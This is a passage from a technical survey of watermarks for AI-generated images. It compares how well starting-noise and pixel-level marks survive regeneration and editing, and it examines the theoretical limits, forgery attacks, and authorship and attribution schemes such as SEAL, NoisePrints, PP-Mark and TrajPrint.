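| 25 steps, twice | 1.0 | 0.8 | 24.9 | 10.4 | 90.8 | 51.9 |
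| Guided, from pure noise | 1.2 | 0.9 | 77.8 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 86.9 |
| Video, last frame | 23.2 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| Average | 12.3 | 1.2 | 65.4 | 58.0 | 90.9 | 73.5 |

Random guessing would find 1% of marks at this threshold. Detection of TrustMark and Stable Signature, which change pictures only slightly, fell to about that rate after even the lightest regeneration, consistent with the removal guarantee. The three starting-noise marks withstood light regeneration well, but detectors missed most RingID and GaussMarker marks when the model rebuilt more of the picture.

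The peak noise level seems to matter more than the total number of steps. The detector found 84% of RingID's marks after four rounds of 8 steps (32 in total), but only 33% after one round of 30. Each 8-step round leaves the image's broad layout nearly intact, and the next round starts from that result.

Guided regeneration gives the clearest evidence that the picture's visible content carries the mark. The new picture starts from noise unrelated to the original latent, so the mark can reach it only through the description of content and layout. All three starting-noise detectors still found at least 78% of the marks.

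SERUM's detector was not trained on regenerated pictures. *SERUM* attributes its lead to reading the latent directly, which avoids the errors that inversion adds, and to working on latents instead of pixels. The strength of the mark may matter as much, since SERUM's array makes up half the variance of the starting noise, far more than RingID's patterns. A comparison at equal strength would separate the two explanations. Training on ordinary edits also helped. Without it, detection after 30 steps fell from 88.5% to 52.3%.

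A removal attempt succeeds only if the picture remains usable, and the table gives detection rates but not how much each test changed the pictures. The 30-step result in particular could mean a good copy without the watermark or one too poor to use.

### Mild regeneration on newer models

*CLaW* tested a much milder regeneration on two rectified-flow models. The strength was 0.15, which nominally takes the picture 15% of the way back to noise. The test used a 20-step schedule, a guidance strength of 4.5 and prompts from the test set. The table gives F1 scores. SFW is Lee and Cho's symmetric version of the ring key.

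| Scheme | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 0.788 | 0.710 |
| Gaussian Shading | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| RingID | 0.788 | 0.000 |
| PRC | 0.745 | 0.000 |
| WIND | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| GaussMarker | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SFW | 0.974 | 0.040 |
| CLaW | 0.974 | 0.974 |

Several starting-noise marks did better than CLaW in the CLaW paper. CLaW's score and AUC together imply that its detector found 95% of the marks with no false positives. WIND's score on FLUX implies that its detector found every mark but also flagged 8% of the unmarked pictures, so the problem there was its detection threshold.

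RingID and PRC failed completely on FLUX after regeneration, probably because FLUX inversion is sensitive to damage in general. In the same paper, blur also reduced both to 0.000 on that model, and JPEG compression left RingID at 0.010. Gaussian Shading's detector also uses inversion, but its bit accuracy fell only to 0.81 on FLUX, and a 256-bit message can be matched at much lower accuracy.

Because CLaW makes only small pixel changes, the removal guarantee applies to it when enough noise is added. The guarantee does not cover marks that change the layout.

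### Training a mark to withstand regeneration

A designer can also include regeneration in training. Pandit (2026), in *BiSLW*, does this for a mark in the finished latent, just before the decoder turns it into pixels. The scheme works as follows:

1. Apply a discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to each layer of the latent.
2. Split the result into low frequencies, which mainly describe the layout, and high frequencies, which mainly describe texture.
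3. Let two small networks write the same message into the two bands, with more strength in the low one.
4. Reverse the transform and decode the picture.

The detector encodes the picture, splits the frequencies in the same way, reads the message from each band and averages the two readings. A penalty in training keeps the readings consistent. Each training step also applies one kind of damage to the marked picture. One kind is regeneration, in which the program adds noise to the latent and the diffusion network removes it.

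The BiSLW abstract reports near-perfect bit accuracy "under aggressive regeneration". The claim is hard to assess because the paper's test protocol lists crops, resizing, rotation, blur, contrast, brightness, JPEG compression and a combination of them, but not regeneration. With 32-bit messages, BiSLW had a PSNR of 37.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 3.4 brightness levels. Training may help its detector use whatever signal remains, but it can't raise detection above the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved.

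A determined attacker can do better than the fixed procedures used in all these tests. Work published in 2026 reports that resampling pictures along a new random path removes watermarks at rates of 95% to 100% across nine schemes. PGID cannot undo this resampling.

### Is the message independent of the picture's content?

Two theoretical papers reach a more general conclusion than the measurements support. In *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing*, Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that regeneration eventually destroys every message. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another.

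Their argument has three steps. They model marking as a small addition to the latent, z_0 = z_clean + δ_m, where m is the message and δ_m has a limited length. As the noise increases and ᾱ approaches 0, the information about m in the noisy latent approaches 0. Finally, they assume that the rebuilt picture depends on the noisy latent only through its high-level content C, such as the objects and their layout. If M is the message and I′ the rebuilt picture, it follows that

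information between M and I′ ≤ information between M and C.

They also assume that the message is independent of the content, so the right-hand side is about 0 and the best possible decoder can only guess.

The independence assumption is reasonable for a mark added to a finished picture, but it fails for starting-noise watermarks. A simple example is a scheme with a one-bit message and a one-bit key, in which a cat stands on the left if the two bits are equal and on the right if they differ. Message and content are independent for anyone who lacks the key, but someone who has it can work out the message from the cat's position. The message therefore survives any regeneration that leaves the cat in place.

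Gaussian Shading works on the same principle, because the keystream flips the message bits before they set the signs of the noise. The assumption needs to hold for a detector that has the key, but it doesn't. The inequality may still be true, but its right-hand side can be large.

Another difficulty is that as noise increases without limit and ᾱ approaches 0, the noisy latent loses all information about the picture's content as well as the message. The model can then rebuild a picture that resembles the original only with outside help, such as a caption or the original picture used as a reference. Ni and colleagues allow for this help, but a reference picture can carry the watermark into the rebuilt picture, as SERUM's guided test shows.

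The experiments cover only watermarks added to finished pictures. After full regeneration, bit accuracy was 55% for StegaStamp, 57% for TrustMark and 60% for VINE, which was trained to withstand AI editing. These measurements look doubtful, because the paper reports a structural similarity above 0.95 between the original and regenerated pictures while describing a setting that uses the original only as a source of noise. A picture rebuilt from almost pure noise would normally differ much more.

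Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, give a bound that applies to a finite amount of noise. If the latents for two messages lie a distance Δ apart, their noisy versions have a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well a detector could tell them apart, of

ᾱ Δ² / (2 (1 − ᾱ)).

The average of this quantity over pairs of messages is an upper limit on the information that can remain. For the faint mark in the earlier example, with Δ = 2.56 and ᾱ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.5 bits. By Fano's inequality, the error rate for a message of B bits is then at least 1 − (information + 1)/B. For 100 bits, at least 98% of messages would contain an error.

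This bound assumes that different messages change the picture only slightly. For two unrelated latents, with Δ = 181, the same formula gives about 2,600 bits, ten times what a 256-bit message needs. The proof therefore applies to faint marks and, like Zhao and colleagues' theorem, does not settle whether marks that change the layout survive. Gu and colleagues limit their main claim to pixel-level marks.

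### Limits for marks that pass through a fixed generator

A theory of starting-noise marks has to allow the message to influence the picture. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (Jeon, Lee and Lim, September 2026) does this by treating the generator as a fixed channel from a latent to a picture. The provider chooses the latent but cannot change the channel. For every message, the pictures must follow exactly the usual distribution when averaged over the secret key.

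They also assume independence, but between the message and the context, which can be as little as the user's prompt. This is much easier to accept because the user writes the prompt before the provider marks anything. The layout remains free to carry the message. If the context also included the layout, the model would exclude much of what starting-noise marks use.

In their model, someone who regenerates a picture passes a new latent through the same generator. The result must still look like an ordinary output, and it may differ from the previous picture by only a set amount. They solve the case in which a "picture" is a single number made of three parts: the context, the provider's latent with variance σ_U², and noise from the generator with variance σ_Z². Write σ² for σ_U² + σ_Z², and R for the number of secret key bits per number. After L rounds of regeneration, the provider can still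 send

½ log₂( σ² / (σ² − β^(2L) σ_U² (1 − 2^(−2R))) )

bits per number. The factor β is the correlation that remains after one round. If each round changes the number by a mean squared amount D, then β = 1 − D/(2σ²).

With the paper's example values (σ_U² = 4, σ_Z² = 1 and R = 2), the provider can send 1.00 bit without regeneration. This falls to 0.66 bits after one round of the gentlest possible regeneration (β = 0.894), 0.47 after two rounds, 0.20 after five and 0.06 after ten. If the attacker discards the number and draws a new one, β is 0 and the provider can send no information.

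This model supports a more moderate conclusion than Ni and colleagues' limit. A message can survive as long as the new picture stays correlated with the old one, although each round of regeneration reduces how much information the message can hold. Each regenerated picture can still be an ordinary output, so a lack of visible damage doesn't show that the mark is intact.

The formulas are much simpler than real image models because they describe one Gaussian number at a time. The result for several rounds covers only one form of regeneration, which Jeon and colleagues do not claim is the most damaging. The inevitable loss in each round comes from the generator's own noise, so if σ_Z² is 0, the gentlest round changes nothing. DDIM sampling adds no such noise, but in practice the person regenerating the picture adds noise deliberately.

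### An impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand*, which Hanlin Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, contains a theorem that does cover marks in the layout. It concerns "strong" watermarks, meaning marks that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without making the output noticeably worse. Under two assumptions, no such watermark exists, even if the detector's key is secret:

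- The attacker can judge whether an output is a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of them in a row can lead from any good output to almost any other.

In the proof, the attacker alters the picture through a random walk, keeping each change that preserves quality and rejecting the others. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice among all good pictures for the prompt. A useful detector rarely flags unmarked pictures, so it will rarely flag this one. The proof does not depend on the size of the mark or its independence from the content.

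For images, the first assumption is fairly plausible, because programs can already score, though imperfectly, an image's quality and how well it matches a prompt. The second is harder to check. The good images for a prompt might form separate groups that small changes cannot move between, or the walk might take too long to be practical. The theorem does not provide a measured removal rate for any particular scheme.

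The walk also preserves quality, but it may end at a different picture. That doesn't matter to someone who wants any good picture of a harbour at sunset, though they could also run an open model without a watermark. It does matter if they want to keep a particular picture, such as a convincing fake of a specific event, because the walk isn't guaranteed to end near it. The theorem therefore rules out watermarks that withstand every quality-preserving change, but it doesn't establish how well a watermark can survive in a close copy.

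### Everyday AI editing

Deliberate removal has received most of the attention. The tests above measure it, and a 2024 NeurIPS competition asked participants to erase invisible watermarks. But most people who use an AI editor only want a larger or cleaner picture, a new background or a short animation, and they may remove a watermark without knowing it was there.

The available measurements cover only some of these uses. *CLaW* tested two kinds of AI restoration on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: enlargement to four times the size (with and without shrinking afterwards) and noise removal. Gaussian Shading and GaussMarker had F1 scores of 1.000 on both, and WIND scored about 0.99. CLaW scored 0.947 after enlargement and 0.985 after noise removal, and PRC scored 0.795 and 0.621. RivaGAN scored only 0.371 and 0.039, so an ordinary clean-up tool can erase a faint mark. RingID scored 0.000 in all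 ten conditions, including the mildest, so there may have been a fault in the setup.

Animating a marked picture damages the mark more. In SERUM's video test, the best detector found 58% of marks in the last frame, and the other two starting-noise detectors found about 40%. A video model regenerates the picture and also moves objects and reveals new background. Similar movement makes marks hard to read in cropped and rotated pictures.

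There is less evidence on edits that people request in words. Lee and Cho tested Tree-Ring, but its detection rate was already low before any AI editing, so their results are of little help. W-Bench, a benchmark introduced with VINE, includes local and global edits from text instructions. According to Ni and colleagues, VINE did better on it than earlier marks, but VINE marks finished pictures, so its score is weak evidence about marks in the starting noise. Gu and colleagues discuss instruction-based editing, object insertion and dragging in detail, but they state that their numerical results are hypothetical.

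Whether a watermark survives an AI edit probably depends on how much noise the editor adds, how much of the picture the model has to invent, and whether the editor also adjusts the latent to meet a constraint, such as moving an object to a chosen point. An edit that replaces one object may leave most of the latent in place. If an editor rebuilds 60% of a picture marked with Gaussian Shading, and inversion still gets 86% of the signs right in the rest, about 38 of the 64 copies of each bit become random and 26 remain useful. If the errors are independent, the majority vote still recovers about 99% of the bits. Repainting the whole picture in another style leaves no area untouched, so its effect on the mark should be much closer to that of heavy regeneration.

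## What a detected mark proves about origin

A positive test shows that the noise recovered from a picture resembles a secret pattern. Concluding that a particular model or user made the picture requires further assumptions. The most doubtful is that nobody copied the mark from another picture.

### From a matching key to a person

Naming a user from a starting-noise watermark requires four things to be true:

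- The match is not a coincidence. A low false-positive rate ensures this, provided that it covers every key the provider tried.
- Only the provider can write the key. In Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, PRC and WIND, anyone with the secret needed to read a mark can also write one. An outside auditor who receives the key could therefore mark any picture, and so could a dishonest employee.
- The provider's records link the key or message to the right account, and the account holder was the one using it. Nothing in the picture can confirm this.
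- Nobody transferred the mark from another picture.

Naming only the model requires all of these except the user record.

A very low false-positive rate makes coincidental matches rare, but it doesn't reduce the other three explanations for a detected mark. Suppose a provider investigates 1,000 harmful pictures that carry users' marks, and forgers made 50 of them. If the provider accuses the user whose mark appears on each picture, 5% of the accusations would be false, even if coincidental matches occur only once in a million pictures.

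### Marks copied onto other pictures

Watermarks can be forged through imprint attacks, which PGID was designed to counter. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) transferred Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading marks to unrelated pictures without access to the provider's model. With 100,000 registered users and a nominal false-positive rate of one in a million, the Gaussian Shading detector attributed at least 95% of the forgeries to the innocent user whose mark had been copied, in the strongest test on each of four models. Adjusting the detection threshold was not an effective defence.

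A forger can copy an encrypted message without reading it, so keeping the key secret does not prevent forgery. The undetectability proofs for Gaussian Shading and PRC don't rule it out either. They show that outsiders can't recognise a mark, but a forger who takes a picture from the provider's service already knows it has one.

Forgery undermines attribution. Strangers can frame a user with a single marked picture that the user has posted. A user who did make a harmful picture can plausibly claim that someone forged the mark. A forger can also discredit a genuine photograph by making it test positive as AI-generated. PGID rejected most such forgeries, but nobody has tested it against a forger who knows about it. According to AlphaGalileo's *Semantic watermarks for AI image recognition can be easily manipulated*, a press release about the work, the researchers think this approach to watermarking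 must be fundamentally rethought.

A provider could archive every picture it generates and compare suspicious pictures with the archive. But the archive would keep growing and would need protection, and outsiders could not independently check the result.

### SEAL: a key that depends on the content

Arabi, Witter and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, avoid the archive by making the starting noise depend on what the picture shows. All four of them also worked on WIND. To mark a picture, the provider does the following:

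1. Generate a trial picture from the prompt with ordinary noise.
2. Caption it with a captioning model, and turn the caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Divide the starting noise into 1,024 patches. For each patch, compare the caption's numbers with b secret random directions, which gives b bits.
4. Hash these bits with the patch number and a secret salt, and use the result as the seed for that patch's noise.
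5. Generate the final picture from the assembled noise.

The detector captions the suspicious picture, works out what noise the caption should give, and counts how many patches match the noise recovered by inversion. If θ is the angle between the original caption's numbers and the new caption's, each patch gets the same seed with probability

(1 − θ/180°)^b.

With b = 4, about 202 patches match on average at an angle of 60°, and about 98 match at 80°. If the threshold is 142, the detector accepts 99.2% of pictures at 65°, 1.1% at 75° and about three in a million at 80°. This calculation assumes that the detector always correctly determines whether a recovered patch matches, which is optimistic when inversion is so inexact.

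The separation was much weaker in the tests, which used b = 7. Arabi and colleagues gave a forger the provider's model, which let the forger recover the noise from a marked picture and reuse it with a different prompt. SEAL's AUC for rejecting these pictures was 0.708, compared with 0.000 for Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and WIND. An AUC of 0.708 is still too low for a reliable accusation, and it doesn't show how many forgeries would pass at a chosen threshold.

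Someone can also edit a genuine marked picture to make it offensive. Researchers tested SEAL against this kind of edit by pasting a cat into marked pictures, at 30% to 60% of the picture's width and height. The ordinary SEAL detector had an AUC of only 0.551, probably because most patches still matched. A closer check, which tries all 2^b possible noises for each patch and looks for failures that cluster in one area, raised the AUC to 0.982 and can show where the edit is.

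The provider can then report that the picture is marked but edited, which is fairer to the user than a plain positive result. SEAL is less useful against edits that change what a picture means but barely change its caption or layout, such as swapping one politician's face for another's.

This protection makes the mark easier to lose. SEAL's average detection rate after ordinary edits was 0.896, lower than some other schemes' rates, and Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL is more vulnerable to deliberate removal. They see this as an inherent trade-off, since a mark that survives more changes is also easier to attach to something else.

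### NoisePrints: proving knowledge of a seed

The schemes above let a provider test a picture of unknown origin. *NoisePrints* (Goren, Katzir and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses the case where a creator claims a picture. The creator chooses a secret seed, hashes it, uses the hash to draw ordinary Gaussian noise, and generates the picture from that noise as usual. To check the claim, a verifier redraws the noise from the seed and computes the cosine similarity between the noise and the picture's latent.

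The check requires only the encoder, which is often public, and works without inversion or access to the diffusion model's weights. It works because a finished latent still resembles its own starting noise. The average similarity was 0.482 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 0.202 on FLUX.1-dev. The threshold for Stable Diffusion is 0.102, which is 13 standard deviations above the average for unrelated noise, so a randomly chosen seed has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing. At thresholds set for that rate, 99% to 100% of genuine pictures passed on five image and video models.

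This tiny false-claim rate applies only to someone guessing a seed for a fixed picture. A false claimant could instead alter the picture until it matches a seed of their own. Goren and colleagues therefore add a dispute procedure in which each claimant's seed must match both their own version of the picture and their rival's. The original seed normally still matches the altered copy, but the false claimant's seed does not match the original. If both claimants pass or both fail, the dispute is unresolved. The procedure works only if the real creator learns of the false claim and still has the seed and the picture.

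Goren and colleagues acknowledge that the same weakness makes NoisePrints unsuitable for deciding whether a picture is real or AI-generated, because someone could alter a photograph to match a seed.

In tests at the 2⁻¹²⁸ threshold, the check accepted over 90% of edited pictures that remained in reasonable condition. It accepted all rotated or cropped pictures once they were realigned. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, encoding took 0.037 seconds, inversion took 3.2 seconds, and the comparison took less than a thousandth of a second.

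Showing the seed to a verifier is risky, because anyone who knows it can regenerate the noise and try to remove its traces from the picture. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets the claimant prove they know a seed whose noise matches the picture closely enough, without revealing the seed. The seed can also include a public text that names the owner, so nobody can reuse the proof under another name.

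### PP-Mark: verification by anyone

Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, let the public check a mark without learning the producer's key. The producer hashes the prompt, random seed, model name and picture size, then hashes the result with the secret key. The output is a public number, which determines a Gaussian value g and a sign s, either +1 or −1, for each position in one layer of the starting noise. The noise value is

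z = (g + 4s) / sqrt(17).

These values cluster around +0.97 and −0.97 with a spread of about 0.24, so the noise in this layer is far from Gaussian. The pictures also matched their prompts slightly less well than pictures made with seven of the eight other watermarks compared.

Anyone with the model can invert a picture and compare the recovered noise with the expected signs at 1,000 positions. Ko and Kim call this Score mode. Accept mode also requires a receipt, which is a zero-knowledge proof that the public number comes from a secret key and that the producer's recorded noise values follow from that number. The receipt contains a hash of the pixels, so changing a single pixel invalidates it.

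Score mode tolerates image edits better than accept mode but is easier to fool with forgeries. It detected 94% of marks after JPEG compression at quality 25 and 87% after an enlarged crop. But at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker with full access to the detector made it accept 76% of forgeries on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 11% on Stable Diffusion XL. Accept mode accepted none of the forgeries, but it rejects genuine pictures that a social network has compressed.

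Ko and Kim also report that Score mode accepted less than 1% of forgeries made by the method of Müller and colleagues. But those forgeries carried marks copied from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading pictures, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to copy PP-Mark's own mark.

The security proof for Accept mode covers outsiders who don't have the key, but a dishonest producer is harder to rule out. The receipt shows that the recorded noise follows from the key, but not that the picture came from that noise. A producer could therefore take an unmarked photograph and try different random seeds until the expected signs matched it. If each try has a 0.7% chance of matching, 10,000 tries would give about 70 matches, and the producer could apparently issue a valid receipt for any of them.

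A stricter threshold would largely prevent random patterns from passing as the mark. In one of Ko and Kim's tests, the best of 10,000 random patterns scored 3.88 on average, above the threshold of 2.47. The lowest score for a genuine unedited picture was 17.4. However, a stricter threshold would also miss more edited pictures.

Issuing a receipt takes an estimated 17 seconds, and the receipt file is 2.8 megabytes. If the receipt is lost, the picture can be checked only in Score mode. Anyone who steals the producer's key can issue valid receipts. Ko and Kim concede that an ordinary digital signature is simpler and preferable if people trust the producer and only want to know whether a file has changed.

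### Proof-of-Authorship: regenerating the original

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, use no secrets at all. An author registers a public identity. A hash function combines it with the prompt, the model settings and some random bits to give the seed for the starting noise. In a dispute, an adjudicator repeats the calculation, regenerates the original picture and compares its whole latent with that of the contested picture:

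T = (1/d) Σ a_j b_j,

where d is the number of entries. The adjudicator then generates many other pictures from the same prompt with random noise, to estimate how often one would match the original as closely as the contested picture does. A judge accepts the claim if this probability is small enough, for example below 2⁻⁵⁰.

A rival who knows all the author's settings still can't easily find noise that gives a similar picture under another identity. Changing the identity, the prompt or the random bits changes the seed unpredictably, so the rival can only guess. At a threshold of 2⁻⁵⁰, a billion guesses would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success. A prompt designed to give nearly the same picture from any noise would not help, because the adjudicator's random pictures would match too.

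Measuring a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ directly would take about a quadrillion pictures, so the adjudicator generates about 8,300, fits a bell-shaped curve to their similarity scores and extrapolates. Lee and colleagues checked such extrapolations down to 2⁻¹⁷ for 100 prompts. The fitted curve sometimes underestimated a forger's chance of success by a factor of nearly four, but the more cautious bound that the adjudicator uses always overestimated it. These checks support the method down to 2⁻¹⁷, but extrapolating further to 2⁻⁵⁰ still depends on the shape of the curve.

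The tests covered unedited pictures and pictures altered by noise, JPEG compression or slight geometric changes, on two models with 100 prompts per condition. The judge rejected one genuine claim, after JPEG compression at quality 10, and accepted no false ones. No regenerated copy escaped attribution at the 2⁻⁵⁰ threshold. For the geometric changes, the judge knew the exact transformation, which favors the method.

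The lack of secrets also limits what a successful claim proves. Anyone can look up another person's registered identity, use it to generate an offensive picture and publish the settings, and the adjudicator would find a perfect match. A match is therefore good evidence against someone who falsely claims an author's picture, but poor evidence that an author made a picture they deny making. A digital signature on the settings would help, but the author would again have to protect a secret.

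### TrajPrint: whose model is this?

A company may suspect that a competitor's service runs a stolen copy of its model. Watermarks in the starting noise don't help, because the competitor can draw its own noise. A model fingerprint identifies a model by its behavior, without changing the model. *Fingerprinting Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Teng, 2025) presents an early method for diffusion models, but it requires control over the intermediate denoising steps.

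Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting*, need to control only the starting noise. (They are not the group that developed OSI.) Their method, TrajPrint, has these steps:

1. Add a 48-bit message to a picture with an ordinary watermark for finished pictures.
2. Invert the picture with the owner's model.
3. Adjust the recovered noise for 200 rounds so that the model turns it back into the picture with the message intact, while keeping it close to the inverted noise.
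4. Give this noise to the suspected service and read the message from the result.

The same model follows nearly the same sampling trajectory and reproduces the message, while another model turns the noise into a different or badly distorted picture. In tests with 20 pictures on each of five models, the bit accuracy was 0.978 to 0.998 on the right model and 0.525 to 0.594 on the others. Bit accuracy stayed at 0.916 or above after the right model was fine-tuned, but fell to between 0.705 and 0.862 after the heaviest pruning, which deletes some of the weights.

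Chen and colleagues accuse a service of copying when a statistical test rejects a bit accuracy of 0.5 with a p-value below 0.001. No unrelated model reached that level, but all 20 comparisons between different models gave an accuracy slightly above 0.5. With enough pictures, the test would therefore flag unrelated models too. For the pair with an accuracy of 0.594, the p-value was 0.032 with 20 pictures and would probably fall below 0.001 with 100. Requiring an accuracy of at least 0.7, for example, would be safer.

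TrajPrint identifies a model and leaves its ordinary pictures unmarked, so it can't show who made a picture found online. It can't show that a model was stolen either, since a licensed copy would respond in the same way. It also works only if the service samples deterministically and lets users supply their own starting noise, but many commercial services accept only a prompt.

### Who can check, and whom they have to trust

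With an ordinary watermark, a provider can start the check itself and trace a picture even if its maker wants to stay hidden. NoisePrints, Proof-of-Authorship and PAI instead test a claim that someone makes, and a person who made a harmful picture has no reason to make one.

| Design | Who can check | What they need | Main trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading | The provider, or someone it gives the key | Model, key and user records | The checker must not forge marks, and the records must be right |
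| SEAL | The provider, or someone it gives the salt | Model, captioning model and salt | The checker must not forge marks |
| NoisePrints, seed shown | A verifier the creator chooses | Encoder and seed | The verifier must keep the seed secret |
| NoisePrints, zero-knowledge proof | Anyone | Encoder and proof | The verifier learns no secret |
| PP-Mark, Score mode | Anyone with the model | Public number | The producer must have marked the picture honestly |
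| PP-Mark, Accept mode | Anyone with the model | Public number, receipt and exact pixels | The producer must protect its key and not search for chance matches |
| Proof-of-Authorship | Anyone with the model | Public identity and settings | The judge must assess claims fairly, and nobody must misuse another person's identity |
| TrajPrint | The model's owner, or someone it gives the special noise | A service that accepts chosen noise | The owner must report failed tests as well as successful ones |

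"Anyone with the model" may be a small group. If the model is private, PP-Mark and Proof-of-Authorship both need the owner's cooperation or a trusted third party with confidential access. Only NoisePrints lets an outsider check a picture from a private model, provided the encoder is available.
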